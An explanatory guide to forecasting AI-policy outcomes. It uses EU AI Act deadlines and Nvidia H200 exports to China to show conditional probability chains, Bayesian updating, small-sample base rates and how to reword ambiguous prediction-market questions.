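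Retrying takes time, so a forecaster with a deadline can count on fewer retries than one without. Dropping the difficult parts of a rule makes it more likely that some of it takes effect, but the resulting rule does less. The EU's AI Omnibus passed in time for the August 2026 deadline, but by then companies no longer had to guarantee that their staff understood AI. A forecaster who counts that as the AI Act surviving should also specify which version of the Act they mean.

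Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the probabilities had no empirical basis, that the striking result depended on the assumptions, and that the model fitted only one special kind of implementation. These objections are fair. Nobody had measured how often a federal agency and a port authority reach agreement, so 99 and 95 percent were illustrations. The chain is still useful because it makes a forecaster write down every step, including the routine ones, but nobody should have much confidence in the second digit of the answer.

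### Steps with a shared cause

The most common mistake with a chain of steps is to multiply their *unconditional* probabilities, meaning the chance of each step considered separately. For example, four approvals might all depend on whether a country's leaders want a deal, with a 50 percent chance that they do. If they do, each approval has a 90 percent chance, and if they don't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each approval therefore has a 50 percent chance on its own, and multiplying the four gives 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

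The right answer is much higher. In the half of cases where the leaders want the deal, all four approvals succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In the other half, the probability is only 0.0001. The overall probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.0001, or about 33 percent. The first approval makes it more likely that the leaders want the deal, so the second is 82 percent likely once the first has come through. The third and fourth are 89 and 90 percent likely once the approvals before them have come through.

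One step can also make another less likely, as may have happened when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia soon after Washington reopened H20 sales. If approval by one government makes the other more suspicious, multiplying the steps' separate probabilities gives too high an estimate.

### A worked forecast: 100,000 H200 chips

Suppose a forecaster in mid-January 2026 wants to know whether 100,000 H200s will reach mainland China by the end of the year. The US rule of January 13 has just made licences possible. The events are real, but **every probability below is invented** to show the method.

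The forecaster first checks whether the rule forbids such a number. The rule caps sales to China at half the number of chips sold in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* quotes an estimate of about 2 million sold there, which would put the cap at around a million. The cap therefore doesn't rule out the number, and four steps remain.

The estimate for the licence is 75 percent. Officials no longer start from a presumption of denial, but the office that handles applications had a severe backlog the summer before.

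If a licence is granted, the estimated chance of an order is 90 percent. Chinese developers want the chip badly, and according to a December headline, Nvidia was preparing to ship 82,000 AI chips to China.

*Import permission from Beijing, given the first two: 40 percent.* Chinese officials had urged companies not to buy the weaker H20.

If the first three steps happen, the probability of delivery by December 31 is 70 percent. The chips have to go through a laboratory in the United States and two sets of customs.

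The product is 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.70, or about 19 percent. Doubling the chance of Chinese import permission would double it to 38 percent. Certainty about the American licence would raise it only to 25 percent, though most of the commentary that week was about the American rule.

The Guardian reported on January 17 that China had blocked the chips. Governments sometimes block imports first and negotiate later, so a forecaster might assume that such a report would appear 40 percent of the time if Beijing were going to admit 100,000 chips that year, and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then lowers the chance of import permission from 40 percent to 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), or 25 percent.

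The remaining updates use judgment instead of the formula. The earlier cases offer a useful sign. A company that has to wait for an official's answer cannot ship until the answer comes, so each month without one lowers the chance of delivery.

| Date (2026) | Event | Licence | Order | Import permission | Delivery | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 14 | The US rule is out | 75% | 90% | 40% | 70% | 19% |
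| January 17 | Report that China has blocked the chips | 75% | 90% | 25% | 70% | 12% |
| February 24 | US official says Nvidia has sold none | 70% | 90% | 25% | 60% | 9% |
| May 14 | About ten Chinese firms cleared to buy up to 75,000 each, none delivered | 98% | 90% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| July | Report that Beijing may admit up to 200,000 | 99% | 95% | 35% | 45% | 15% |
| August | Two firms get about 10,000 each, and most chips must stay in Hong Kong | 99% | 95% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
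| November 6 | About 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong | 100% | 95% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| November 17 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping | 100% | 95% | 3% | 40% | 1% |

The February figure comes from Bloomberg Law, the August restriction from Tom's Hardware, and the November events from AsiaOne and Reuters.

In May, the good news on licences hardly changes the forecast. The probability of the licence step rises from 70 to 98 percent, but the chips still haven't arrived even with licences granted, so it is more likely that Beijing is blocking them. The Kalshi price was near 80 percent that month, which doesn't conflict with the forecast because Kalshi's question requires only one chip to enter China, and that is far easier than getting in the 100,000 the forecast requires.

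The forecaster also has to avoid using facts that were not yet public at the time of the forecast. Congress released the official licence records only in November, so the 98 percent in the table is based on what reporters knew in May.

Nvidia's halt changes little. With six weeks left, Beijing's permission matters more, because the chips in Hong Kong could still cross the border without Nvidia sending any more.

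By early December the known deliveries were still well short of 100,000. The chain covers only the licensed route, so it misses the chips that arrived through intermediaries. A careful forecaster would have added a few percentage points in January for everything outside that route. If the answer is No, that won't prove 19 percent was a good forecast, because the result would also be consistent with a forecast of 5 or 35 percent. Only a long series of such forecasts could show which forecasters were good.

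People easily mix up the steps, as the news items listed beside another question show. Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* asked only whether exports to China would be permitted before March 14, 2026, and the answer was No. One factor listed against a Yes was that China's block on the H200 "nullifies approval". Chinese import policy may have influenced Washington, but an American permission would remain in force even if a Chinese block made it useless.

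### Base rates from very small samples

Before looking at the details of a new rule, a forecaster can estimate the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. For AI rules the samples are tiny, and the choice of sample matters more than the arithmetic.

The AI Act set at least seven deadlines for preparatory work, including the standards, the national authorities, the guidelines on high-risk systems and the code of practice. The responsible bodies missed all of them. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, keeps a forecaster from concluding that the EU never meets a deadline. It gives (0 + 1) / (7 + 2), or an 11 percent chance that the next one is met. But the same Commission and the same governments caused most of the delays, so the seven misses are not independent pieces of evidence. If they count as about two independent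 misses, the chance is 25 percent.

The rules' own starting dates have been met more often. The first bans, the model rules and the AI Office's powers all began on time, but the dates for both sets of high-risk rules and the national test programmes moved. Three of the six started on time, which gives 50 percent after the same correction.

For the high-risk rules, now due on December 2, 2027, a forecaster could also look at laws that legislators had already postponed once. New York's hiring law and Colorado's AI Act were both delayed a second time. By Laplace's rule of succession, two out of two gives a 75 percent chance of another postponement, but that is too much to infer from two cases that attracted attention because of their delays. The chance is probably somewhat lower for the high-risk rules, since moving the date again would take another EU law. Anyone who quotes a base rate here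 should say which set of laws it comes from.

Adding New York to the earlier comparison of platform laws gives six records. None had produced a large fine within one year of its starting point, two had done so within two years, and three within three. With Laplace's correction, the chance of a first large fine is about 13 percent within one year, 38 percent within two and 50 percent within three.

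A forecast for the AI Office should count from August 2026, when the office got the power to fine, not from August 2025, when the duties began. That suggests roughly a one in eight chance of a fine by August 2027. But France fined Google eight months after the GDPR took effect, and counting France as a seventh record raises the one-year estimate to 22 percent. That one case nearly doubles the estimate, yet one could also have counted more than two dozen other national authorities, most of which fined no large technology company that year.

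These rates also measure fines imposed rather than fines paid. On a Metaculus question listed beside skmmcj's, five forecasters expected the largest GDPR fine before 2031 to be about €2.6 billion, more than twice the record. Judging by Ireland's figures, the company fined probably won't have paid by 2031.

### Rewriting one question

Manifold's *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China* had a deadline of April 1, 2027, and traders gave Yes a 24 percent chance. (GPUs are the kind of chip used for AI.) The question resolves Yes if Nvidia begins selling its top chips to China "as they were before the 2022 export controls". Its author first attributed the restrictions to the wrong law and later corrected this.

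The main problem is that "top" is ambiguous. If it means the best chips Nvidia had in 2022, the answer may already be Yes, because the H200 is stronger than any of those and some Chinese companies have received it. If it means the best chips Nvidia makes now, the answer is No so far, because Washington still does not allow China to buy the newer Blackwell generation.

"Selling" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia can record a sale while the chips sit in a Hong Kong warehouse. "China" might or might not include Hong Kong. "Resume" specifies no quantity, so a sale of ten chips could count.

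To fix it, the author first has to decide what readers want to know. If they care about how much computing power Chinese developers get, the question should be about arrivals:

> *Will 100,000 Nvidia H200s or stronger chips reach mainland China by April 1, 2027?* The answer is Yes if Reuters, Bloomberg or the Financial Times reports that at least this many have physically arrived since January 13, 2026. Chips in Hong Kong, licences, orders and revenue do not count. If a report gives a range, the lower end counts. If none of the three publishes an estimate of total arrivals in 2027, the question is void.

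The title includes the number so that someone who reads only the title won't mistake a token delivery for open trade. The last sentence matters because no government publishes a count of arrivals. Without that sentence, the question would resolve No for lack of reporting, even if 150,000 chips had arrived.

Readers who care instead about American policy need a second question: "On April 1, 2027, will US rules let officials consider licences for Blackwell chips to mainland China without a presumption of denial?" Anyone can answer that by reading the rule. The two answers could easily differ, and the original 24 percent can't be converted into a forecast for either question because nobody knows which one each trader had in mind.
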